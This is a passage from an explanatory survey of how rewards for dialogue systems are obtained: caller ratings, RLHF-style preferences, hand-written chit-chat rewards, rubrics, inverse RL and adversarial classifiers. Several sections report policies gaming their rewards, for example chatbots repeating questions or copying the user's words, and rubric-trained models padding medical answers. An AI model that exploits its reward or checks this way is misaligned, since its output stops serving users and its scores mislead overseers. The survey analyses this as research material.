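$$k(d,d') = p^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2\,\delta(d,d')$$

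The first part is large when the two vectors are close, and l sets how quickly it falls with distance. The second part, σ_n², applies only when the kernel compares a dialogue with itself (δ is 1 then and 0 otherwise). It lets nearly identical dialogues have different ratings, so one careless answer has little effect on the prediction for the next similar call.

The variance affects whether the program asks. Suppose two dialogues both have a mean score of 2. If the judge has data from many similar calls and the variance is 0.5, the probability of success is 95%, and the program doesn't ask. If the call is unusual and the variance is 8, the probability is 75%, and the program asks.

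The researchers compared this judge with three other sources of reward, training three policies with each. The table gives the percentage of calls that callers rated successful at two stages of training. Only two of the methods continued beyond 500 calls.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, if it matches the task check | 85.0% | – |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | – |
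| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three methods did about equally well up to call 500. After that, the policies trained on raw ratings fell to 87.1%, significantly below the new method's 90.9%. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to the new method's noise term, though they did not test the method without it.

Across the three runs, the program asked for ratings in 454 of 2,550 calls, about 150 ratings per policy, and did without them in the other 82%. The researchers did not compare this with asking the same number of callers at random, so it is unclear how much the choice of calls mattered. Training the embedding also required the 8,565 recorded calls, which a new service would not have.

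The judge was too lenient. Callers rated 204 of the remaining 2,096 calls as failures, and the judge recognised only 52% of these, so about 98 failed calls still earned 20 points. It almost never marked a successful call as a failure. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but rating every call a success would have given 90%. The noise term does not correct this leniency, because it treats errors as random. If most callers accept an incomplete answer, the judge learns to rate such calls as successes.

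### Comparison with the reward model in RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the approach that RLHF later adapted for language models. Its agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents and chose the better clip in each pair, and a neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices.

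The two methods are alike in several ways. Both train a judge alongside the policy, and so collect judgements of what the policy currently does. Christiano and colleagues report that this stops the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Both also allow for careless answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of choosing the first clip is

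$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(R_1 - R_2) + 0.05$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The prediction never goes above 95%, however much better the first clip seems, so one strange choice does not distort the reward very much.

Both methods also choose which questions to ask. The telephone system can ask only about the call that has just ended. Christiano and colleagues could pick from a large pool of clips, and chose the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. In some tasks, selecting pairs this way made performance worse.

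The main difference from language model training is that a caller gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole dialogue instead of comparing two results. These answers become less informative as the policy improves. If half of all calls succeed, a rating carries 1 bit of information, but if 90% succeed, it carries about 0.47 bits on average. A comparison can still show which of two successful dialogues is better. Su and colleagues accepted that people are better at relative judgements than absolute scores, but thought that collecting rankings of dialogues was too expensive for real applications. A caller who wants a restaurant tonight makes one call and has nothing to compare it with, whereas a developer can have a language model answer the same prompt twice.

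The reward model in RLHF seems to have been developed independently of the Cambridge one, though both drew on some of the same earlier work. Christiano and colleagues do not mention the Cambridge work in their review of earlier research, and they say that their basic approach follows work by Akrour and colleagues on learning from preferences. But both groups cite a 2012 study by Sugiyama and colleagues, who asked people to rank pairs of dialogues, and Daniel and colleagues' work on robots that ask for ratings when they are uncertain.

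### Learning from what users say next

A user's next message can also show whether a reply was any good, without the system having to ask. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) used this in a chit-chat system, described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples estimated the user's satisfaction from the latest messages, where one like "What are you talking about?" clearly signals a problem. If the user seemed satisfied, the system saved their message as an example of what a person would say next. If not, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and learned to predict the answer.

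This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the users were paid. Both kinds of example improved the system, however much training data it already had. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies that the system could have used word for word, and such a reply gives much more information than a 0 or 1. Estimating satisfaction also worked significantly better than a method based on the model's own uncertainty. That uncertainty was about the system's replies, whereas the Cambridge judge asked for feedback when it was unsure of the user's verdict, so the result does not count against the Cambridge method.

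Recent research applies the idea to logs of conversations with language models. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses two such collections, WildChat and LMSYS. It finds that the content of the feedback, such as that the user wanted clarification, matters as well as whether it was positive or negative. Its full title calls such feedback informative for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

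*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2026) proposes two ways to learn from these conversations. One uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply, much as Hancock and colleagues' system asked for a better one. The other trains a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account, so the same reply can score differently for different people.

*IEvoAgent* (2026) instead estimates how users tend to react to each kind of reply and scores a reply by the average reaction. It trains the model with KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad label for each reply, like the callers' 1 or 0, rather than a comparison between two replies. The system beat open-source baselines on three benchmarks. Averaging over many users should cancel out careless reactions, but it keeps errors that users share, such as accepting an incomplete answer from a system that sounds competent.

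## Hand-written rewards for neural chit-chat

Chit-chat has no task whose success users can report, as they can when a system helps them find a restaurant. Early attempts to train neural chit-chat systems with reinforcement learning therefore relied mainly on rewards that researchers wrote by hand as formulas for a good reply. Researchers designed these formulas to correct faults caused by the systems' initial training.

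### Why chatbots said "I don't know"

Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le's *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) describes a common design, the sequence-to-sequence model. A recurrent neural network reads the user's message one word at a time, then generates a reply one word at a time. It is trained on pairs of messages and replies from sources such as film subtitles. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to make each recorded reply as probable as possible given the message. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that this objective does not capture the purpose of conversation, which is usually longer-term and involves exchanging information.

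Such models gave the same few replies to almost everything. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained one on subtitles. Four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of the subtitle lines contain "I don't know".

A system that picks the most probable reply can choose one that few people give. Suppose that 95 of 100 recorded replies to "How old are you?" give an age, spread evenly over 50 ages, and the other five are "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.9%, and "I don't know" has 5%, so the system will always say "I don't know".

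### Choosing replies by mutual information

Li, Galley and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T that has the most mutual information with the message S:

$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T\mid S) - \log p(T)$$

A mutual-information score compares how probable a reply is after a particular message with how probable it is after messages in general. If "I don't know" has a probability of 5% after a question about someone's age and 4% in general, it is only 1.25 times as probable as usual. If "Twenty-five" has a probability of 1.9% after the same question and 0.1% in general, it is 19 times as probable as usual, so the system gives the age.

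In practice, the researchers multiplied log p(T) by a weight λ. Subtracting it penalizes fluent sentences as well as dull ones, and some replies came out ungrammatical, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. Bayes' rule also gives an equivalent score:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S) + \lambda \log p(S\mid T)$$

A second model, trained with messages and replies swapped, estimates p(S | T), the probability of the message given the reply. "I don't know" could follow almost anything, so it makes no particular message probable. A program can compute this term only for a complete reply, so the researchers had the ordinary model write a list of candidates and then re-ranked them. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) notes that training the reverse model takes extra time. Re-ranking also can't help if every candidate is dull.

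On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to generated words from 0.107 to 0.270. Judges preferred the re-ranked replies by a small but significant margin, although the researchers had told them to prefer specific replies to generic ones.

Neither score accounts for anything after the next reply. When two copies of the re-ranking model talked to each other, one conversation began with "Where are you going?" and ended with both copies saying "See you later" over and over. The re-ranking score does not penalize a reply that leaves the other speaker with nothing to add.

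### Two chatbots and three rewards

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used reinforcement learning to account for how a reply affects later turns. Their policy was a sequence-to-sequence network, its action was a whole reply, and the state was the last two turns. The system talked to a copy of itself instead of a simulated user with a goal. Each reply *a* earned a reward with three terms.

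Ease of answering is high when the reply is unlikely to draw a dull response:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(d\mid a)}{|d|}$$

Here D is a list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", |D| is the number of replies in it, and |d| is the number of words in reply d. The probabilities come from the ordinary model, which stays fixed while the policy learns.

Information flow penalizes an agent for repeating itself. It compares the vectors h that the network computes for the agent's previous turn, p_i, and its new one, p_{i+1}:

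$$r_2 = -\log \frac{h_{p_i}\cdot h_{p_{i+1}}}{\lVert h_{p_i}\rVert\,\lVert h_{p_{i+1}}\rVert}$$

Semantic coherence is the mutual-information score, with each part divided by the number of words, where q_i is the other agent's last turn:

$$r_3 = \frac{\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a\mid q_i,p_i)}{|a|} + \frac{\log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i\mid a)}{|q_i|}$$

The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

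The trained model answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Invented values show how this reply would be scored. If the dull replies have an average log-probability of −3.0 per word after it, r₁ is 3.0. If its cosine similarity to the system's own previous turn is 0.5, r₂ is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the log-probability per word is −1.6 for the reply given the conversation and −1.2 for the question given the reply, r₃ is −2.8. The weighted total is 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.5 × (−2.8) = −0.48.

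For "I don't know what you are talking about", r₁ might be only 1.2, because one dull reply tends to lead to another, and r₃ might be −3.6, because the reply says little about the question. With the same r₂, the total is −1.33. Both totals are negative, but the agent can't end the conversation to avoid them, as the air-travel learner did, because training fixes the number of turns.

In the first of three training stages, the network learned from about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines. In the second, it was trained on single replies using REINFORCE, with the mutual-information score as the return and a separate network predicting the baseline. At first, REINFORCE was used only for the end of each sentence and maximum-likelihood training for the opening words. REINFORCE was then gradually extended to the whole sentence.

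In the last stage, the two copies talked to each other, and the return was the total reward of the conversation. Early conversations lasted two turns, and later ones lasted up to five. The agents considered five candidate replies per turn, so five turns allowed 3,125 possible conversations. The researchers chose opening messages that were unlikely to draw a dull reply.

### Longer conversations, but no human partner

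The researchers ran each system against itself from 1,000 opening messages. The diversity columns give distinct words and word pairs per word generated.

| System | Turns before the conversation failed | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence-to-sequence | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual-information re-ranking | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

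A conversation failed when an agent gave a reply from a list of eight dull phrases, or one in which more than 80% of the words matched the agent's previous turn. The reward penalized nearly the same faults, so the increase in conversation length mostly confirms that training worked as intended. A system that strung random words together would do very well on the diversity score.

The human judgements are better evidence. Judges compared the reinforcement learning system with the re-ranking one and could call a tie.

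| Judges' question | Reinforcement learning better | Re-ranking better |
|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% |

Single replies hardly improved, but whole conversations did, as one would expect from a reward summed over several turns. However, the judges read conversations between two copies of the same system, and no person talked to the system. Li and colleagues did not test the three reward terms separately or try other weights, so the results don't show which term helped. Some of the gain may have come from the mutual-information stage of training.

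### Bad replies that score well

A reply can score high on ease of answering by ending with a question, even if the question makes no sense. The trained model tended to end its replies with questions.

The information flow reward compares an agent's turn only with its previous one, so an agent can score well by changing the subject, and the model sometimes drifted to less relevant topics. Agents can also earn the reward while repeating a longer cycle of turns. In one simulated conversation, they kept asking each other's name and age, and both kept answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The reward also grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero. A similarity of 0.01 gives 4.6, more than six times the value in the example.

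The forward half of semantic coherence is the old maximum-likelihood score, so it rewards safe replies. The backward half rewards repeating the question, because a message is most predictable from a copy of itself. In the example, answering "How old are you?" with the same words might give r₁ = 2.6, r₂ = 0.69 and r₃ = −2.2. The weighted total is −0.28, which is higher than the sensible reply's total.

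*DialoGPT* (2019) reports an experiment that used the backward probability alone as the reward. The reward rose steadily in training, but the transformer model often learned to repeat the user's sentence. The forward half of the 2016 reward would have discouraged this, but only if copying was improbable enough.

Li and colleagues called the hand-written reward the fundamental problem with their method, because no such formula could cover everything that makes a good conversation. They wrote that the rewards would ideally come from people.

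### Which scores people agreed with

Existing automatic scores were little help. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and phrases a reply shares with a recorded one. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that standard BLEU correlated very weakly, if at all, with people's ratings of replies. On technical support conversations, none of the scores tested correlated significantly with the ratings.

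*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) measured the effect of individual qualities of a chatbot's replies without using reinforcement learning. The study controlled how often the chatbot repeated itself, used rare words and asked questions, and how similar its replies were to the user's last message, then had more than 100 people talk to each of 28 versions. Reducing repetition improved every rating, and using rarer words made the chatbot more engaging. Making replies more similar to the user's message did not help at any setting.

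Asking questions made chatbots more engaging, up to a point. The most engaging chatbot asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, compared with 28.8% for people in the training data. One that asked in 99.5% of turns was less engaging, though only 11.9% of users said it asked too many. The task was to get to know a stranger, so the best rate may be lower in other kinds of conversation. A reward that gives a point for every question keeps pushing the chatbot towards asking one in every turn, even when asking fewer would be more engaging.

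In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on hand-written rewards. The chatbot first learned from 109,000 Reddit conversations, then practised with a fixed copy of itself. The researchers compared REINFORCE, which changed the probability of each word, with a hierarchical method that also changed how the model chose a vector representing the whole reply before writing it. Paid workers talked to each chatbot and rated its quality, fluency, diversity and relevance from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 4 and 28.

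| Reward | How the program computed it | REINFORCE | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning to the user's message | 12.10 | 11.14 |
| Sentiment | Classifier's score for positive emotion | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Toxicity | Penalty for a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Repetition | Penalty for reusing words from earlier turns | 11.92 | 13.12 |
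| Questions | Points for a question word and a question mark | 9.80 | 14.14 |
| All five | Weighted sum, half of it repetition | 13.84 | 14.49 |

The question reward produced both the worst and the best single-reward chatbots. The chatbot trained with REINFORCE learned to ask one question repeatedly, which earned the reward but bored its users. The chatbot trained with the hierarchical method did not do this, so the damage from a crude reward depends partly on what the training method makes easy to change.

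Without reinforcement learning, the chatbot scored 14.27. None of the five rewards beat this score on its own, although those ratings came from a separate comparison. Combining all five with the hierarchical method raised the score by only 0.22. The toxicity reward cut the share of replies with swear words from 1.5% to less than 0.5%, but inoffensive replies could still be irrelevant. For example, when a user called this chatbot an idiot, it talked about its sunroom.

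Similarity did poorly as a reward in both sets of results. It had the lowest total under the hierarchical method, and Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, that it gave the lowest quality of eight rewards. They used a KL penalty to keep the language natural. The designers had good reason to expect similarity to help, since people in friendly conversations tend to match each other's style, but a program can increase similarity by repeating what the user said. When See and colleagues set similarity too high, their chatbot produced lists of related words such as "espresso, latte, tea".

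### Rubrics for language models

Developers of large language models have the same difficulty with open-ended requests, such as those for medical advice, because no program can check the answer. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion k as met (g_k = 1) or not (g_k = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

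$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematics answer is a special case with a single criterion. OpenAI had earlier used general rules in a similar way, such as that refusals should not be judgmental (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). Their method scored 97.1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, against 91.7 for training on human feedback.

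Rubrics seem to have developed independently of the chit-chat rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that trains a model on a fixed set of written principles, and does not cite the dialogue work. Rubrics are also much more precise, because a rubric can require a particular fact in a particular answer, while the 2016 reward used the same three terms for every conversation.

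Policies still exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and compared the judge's grades with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% later. Typically, the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion or just mentioned the right topic. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

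A better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. When the three strong models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The evidence comes from model judges, not people, and from one training run per setting. But it is consistent with the case of the question-asking chatbots, whose reward also gave points for including something and deducted none for including too much.

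Adding up the criteria also lets a model make up for failing one by scoring well on others. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained to give medical advice could miss the one decision that mattered and regain the points with advice nobody had requested. One answer did not tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters in. On physician-written criteria not used in training, the model's advice was less appropriate than the untrained model's. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. The 2016 chit-chat reward was also a sum, so an irrelevant reply could make up for low coherence by being new and easy to answer.

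*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, has the same role as the simulator's error e(π).

Such a bias can reach a released product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

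*RubricArmor* (2026) describes one defence, Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. The RubricArmor method repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Dropout reduces the reward for exploiting any one criterion, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and policies readily learn such faults during training.

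## Rewards inferred from human conversations

Formulas and rubrics require someone to write down in advance what makes a good reply. Recorded human conversations already contain good replies, and researchers have derived rewards from them in two ways. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the speakers seem to have been trying to achieve and rewards the system for achieving it. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to distinguish human replies from the system's, then rewards the system for replies the classifier labels as human.

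### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) credits Tim Paek and Roberto Pieraccini with first suggesting the inverse method for dialogue, in 2008. They proposed recording human operators and learning a reward that would make a system behave like them.

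Inferring a reward is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a restaurant operator can be in two states. In the "unsure" state, the operator has heard a type of food but may have misheard it. In the "sure" state, the caller has confirmed it. The operator can either confirm, which always leads to the sure state, or offer a restaurant, which ends the call. The recorded operators always confirm when unsure and offer when sure. Each of these invented rewards makes that behaviour optimal.

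| Action | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm, in either state | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Offer when unsure | 14 | −100 | 0 |
| Offer when sure | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under reward A, confirming first earns 19 and offering at once earns 14. Under reward B, confirming first earns −1 and offering at once earns −100. Under reward C, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including the operators'.

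Rewards A and B lead to the same behavior in every situation in the recordings but can lead to different behavior in a new one. Suppose the designers also let the system hang up, which earns 0. A system trained on reward A still serves the caller, because that earns 19, but one trained on reward B hangs up, because serving the caller earns −1.

Feature matching, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004, avoids the need to choose a reward. The designer lists features of a call, such as the numbers of confirmations and correct bookings, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The program then looks for a policy with the same average feature totals as the human operators. If both average 1.2 confirmations and 0.9 correct bookings per call, their average rewards are equal under any weights. For example, both are 16.8 when a confirmation subtracts 1 and a correct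 booking adds 20.

Different policies can still have the same averages. One system might confirm once in every call, while another confirms twice in half its calls and never in the rest. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most spread-out distribution of dialogues that matches the averages, so it adds no preferences of its own. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, write the resulting probability of a dialogue τ as

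$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where R(τ) is the return of the dialogue and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible dialogues. The program adjusts the reward until the recorded dialogues are as probable as possible.

In the two-state example, suppose operators can only confirm once before the offer or make the offer immediately, and that they confirm first in 88% of calls. The fitted returns then differ by 2, because e² / (e² + 1) is about 0.88. This rules out all three rewards in the table, since A's gap of 5 would imply 99% and C's gap of 0 would imply 50%. But adding the same amount to both returns wouldn't change these percentages, so we can't tell from the recordings whether a call is worth more than hanging up.

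An RLHF reward model applies the same formula to two answers instead of two dialogues, so again only the difference between their scores matters.

### Expert operators and simulated callers

*Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa, 2010) applied inverse reinforcement learning to dialogue managers that track a belief state. El Asri and colleagues describe the set-up as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a person secretly takes the place of the dialogue manager. The person chooses the system's next act after seeing only the recogniser's error-prone output, and so faces the same uncertainty as the system. According to Takanobu and colleagues, the method relied on linear programming and did not scale well to real applications.

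Two of the three researchers, Chinaei and Chaib-draa, later tried the approach on a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands. *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare* (2014) used 17 dialogues, eight with healthy users and nine with the elderly people the wheelchair was intended for, containing 2,853 utterances. A program that groups words into topics found 11 common intentions, which became the states. It could use context to correct speech recognition errors. When a user said "turn right a little" and the recogniser returned "10 writer little", the program still gave the right intention a probability of 90%, because of what the user had said just before.

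The wheelchair had 24 actions, including asking the user to repeat the command. The reward had 216 weights, one for each combination of an action and one of nine keywords. The learned reward led to the expert's action in all 11 states. However, it gave almost equal value to turning right a little and to following the right-hand wall, because the keyword for both intentions was "right". The expert was the optimal policy already computed with the same model, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a known answer. Chinaei and Chaib-draa planned to use real caregivers' choices next.

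*User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to the user rather than the system. It modelled the user as an agent with its own MDP and learned the reward implied by the user's recorded choices. The simulated user then acts to maximise that reward.

Most simulators fitted to data reproduce how often people said certain things in the recordings. If the policy changes, those frequencies may no longer make sense, as when the bigram caller kept replying to confirmations that contained no question. A simulated user with a reward can work out a new response, and El Asri and colleagues say this one can adapt when the system's strategy changes. But it is only as good as the inferred reward, and recordings made with one system could be explained by several different rewards.

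Recordings also include people with different habits. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* used the same method to identify and simulate separate kinds of user behaviour instead of one average caller.

### Spreading a rating over a call

An expert can't demonstrate every decision a system has to make. El Asri and colleagues worked on a telephone line for booking a technician to repair a landline, where the system chose between a neutral, a calm and a lively speaking style at eight points in the call. No operator knows which style works best, because that can only be learned from the results of many calls. The researchers therefore learned the reward from 740 calls that users had rated from −1 to 1, and tried two ways of dividing each rating among the steps of the call.

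One method uses the ratings to estimate the value V(s) of each state and gives each step the reward γV(s′) − V(s). As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel. But the value of the last state is not set to zero, so the total reward depends on how the call ends, and the system receives part of that reward before the call ends.

The other method gives each transition between states its own reward, chosen so that the rewards in each call add up as closely as possible to the call's rating. Different sets of rewards could fit the ratings equally well. One state always led back to the state before it, so the ratings could determine the combined reward for the two steps but not the reward for each. El Asri and colleagues preferred small values in such cases.

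Both methods were fitted on 540 calls and tested on another 200. The average gap between the learned return and the user's rating was 0.31 for the first method and 0.29 for the second, on a scale 2 points wide. When the ratings were replaced with a formula based on task completion, time-outs, rejections and length, the gaps fell to 0.03 and 0.07. The system recorded every quantity in the formula, but users' ratings also depended on things it did not record. For example, some callers accepted an appointment on a different day from the one in their instructions and gave the call a low rating. The system's records did not distinguish these calls from successful bookings, so the learned reward was too high.

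El Asri and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on either reward. They also doubted that matching the numbers was the right aim and suggested it might be better to preserve the order in which people ranked the dialogues. Developers do something similar when they fit RLHF reward models to comparisons.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, point out that most inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it solves a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. Takanobu and colleagues avoided this with Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), which improves the reward and the policy in turn. They used the 10,483 conversations between people in MultiWOZ, which cover seven domains.

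A small neural network, f(s, a), computes the reward for a system action in a given state. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of human dialogues, and have the current policy hold a batch with a simulated user.
2. Adjust f to raise its average score on the human operators' actions and lower it on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's turns the reward $\hat r = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$.
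4. Update the policy with PPO.

The second term in the reward comes from the maximum-entropy principle. Suppose f gives an action a score of 0.5. If the policy takes that action 90% of the time, the reward is 0.6, and if it takes it 10% of the time, the reward is 2.8. This encourages the policy to keep using several good actions instead of only one. Takanobu and colleagues explain that many different policies could account for the same human conversations.

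GDPL was compared with policies trained on a hand-written reward of +80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. All the policies first learned to copy the human dialogues. The table gives results with the agenda-based simulated user. A dialogue counted as successful if the system gave all the requested information and every booking met the user's constraints.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Success | Turns |
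|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Hand-written | 28.9% | 3.0 |
| ACER | Hand-written | 50.8% | 10.5 |
| PPO | Hand-written | 59.1% | 9.8 |
| Liu and Lane's method | Classifier, one score per dialogue | 61.2% | 12.5 |
| GDPL, all reward at the end | Learned | 76.4% | 7.5 |
| GDPL | Learned, every turn | 86.5% | 7.6 |
| Human operators | – | 75.0% | 7.4 |

GDPL and the PPO baseline differ only in the reward, so the learned reward accounts for the gain of 27 percentage points. About 10 of those points come from giving the reward at every turn, and the rest presumably come from what the reward measures. The learned reward was also consistent with the success check, although it was computed without the user's goal. The average return was 11.2 for the 865 successful test dialogues and −71.6 for the 135 failures.

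The Gaussian-process policy ended dialogues prematurely, after three turns, which Takanobu and colleagues attribute to the turn penalty. But success earned 120 points more than failure, so an extra turn increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The policy may instead have learned poorly in such a large task.

GDPL's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. Users in the recorded conversations probably forgot to ask for some of the details on their instructions, which the simulated user never does, and the success check counted these conversations as failures, as in the Cote example. When the researchers switched to a neural simulated user, GDPL succeeded in only 19.7% of dialogues, against 18.3% for PPO. They attributed the low rates to the neural user's often unreasonable replies. The result shows that a reward learned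 from people does not protect a policy from a bad simulator.

Paid judges also read pairs of simulated dialogues on the same task, one with GDPL and one with a rival system, but nobody talked to any of the systems. The judges rated GDPL better at completing the task in 59 of 100 pairs with PPO, and PPO better in 10. Against Liu and Lane's method, they rated GDPL better in 61 pairs and worse in 15.

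### A classifier that looks for machine replies

The best-known attempt to use a classifier's score as a reward was in chit-chat, which has no outcome, such as a booking, to check. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) started from the Turing test, in which a judge talks with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Much of the same team had designed the three-part chit-chat reward of 2016, and they now wanted a reward that did not depend on a list of good qualities.

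Li and colleagues trained two networks: a generator, which is a sequence-to-sequence model that writes replies, and a discriminator, which is a classifier that estimates Q₊, the probability that a person wrote the last reply in a conversation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced this pairing for images in 2014 as generative adversarial networks. With images, the discriminator's error can be traced back through the picture to work out how the generator should change each pixel. Words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly in this way. Policy gradient methods need only a score, so Li and colleagues used REINFORCE, with Q₊ as the return for the whole reply. Training alternates between five discriminator updates and one generator update.

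A single score for a whole reply is too coarse to separate its good words from its bad ones. Suppose the message is "What's your name?", the human reply is "I am John", and the generator writes "I don't know". The discriminator gives the generated reply a low score, and REINFORCE makes all three words less likely, including "I", even though that is a good way to begin and only "don't" and "know" made the reply bad.

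The researchers therefore scored every partial reply. In one method, the generator completes each partial reply five times, and the discriminator's average score for the five completions becomes the reward for the latest word. To illustrate with invented numbers, if completions of "I" average 0.5, the same as the baseline, the word's probability does not change. If completions of "I don't" average 0.15, "don't" becomes less likely. This method is slow because a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. The other method trains the discriminator to score partial replies directly, which is much faster but makes it less accurate. Li and colleagues preferred the slow method when they had time for it.

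### When the discriminator wins

Training on this reward alone broke down after a few hours, even though the generator had started as an ordinary trained model. If the generator gets worse for a few batches, the discriminator learns to spot nearly all its replies. Every reply then scores close to zero, so the scores no longer distinguish better replies from worse ones. The generator has no information about what a good reply would be and is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

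After each update on its own reply, the generator also trains on the human reply to the same message, with a reward of 1. This is equivalent to ordinary maximum-likelihood training, so the method alternates between imitating human replies and learning to produce replies that the discriminator classifies as human. Training on human replies corrects the generator when it begins to drift, regardless of the state of the discriminator. The KL penalty in RLHF also limits drift, but by penalizing divergence from an earlier version of the model instead of training on fresh examples.

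### How human the replies were

Li and colleagues evaluated each system by training a new classifier to tell its replies from people's and measuring how often the classifier was wrong. If the replies were indistinguishable from people's, the classifier would be wrong half the time. The researchers also measured how well a classifier could tell the system's replies from randomly chosen human lines, because a system can look human by producing random text.

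| System | Fooled the classifier | Told apart from random human lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, most probable word each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Mutual-information re-ranking | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary model, words drawn at random | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial, one score per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, partial replies scored | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Drawing words at random from the model's own probabilities did by far the best on the first measure, but the replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical, which lowered its score on the second. Adversarial training did better than the remaining systems shown, though the classifier still recognised about nine in ten of its replies as machine-generated.

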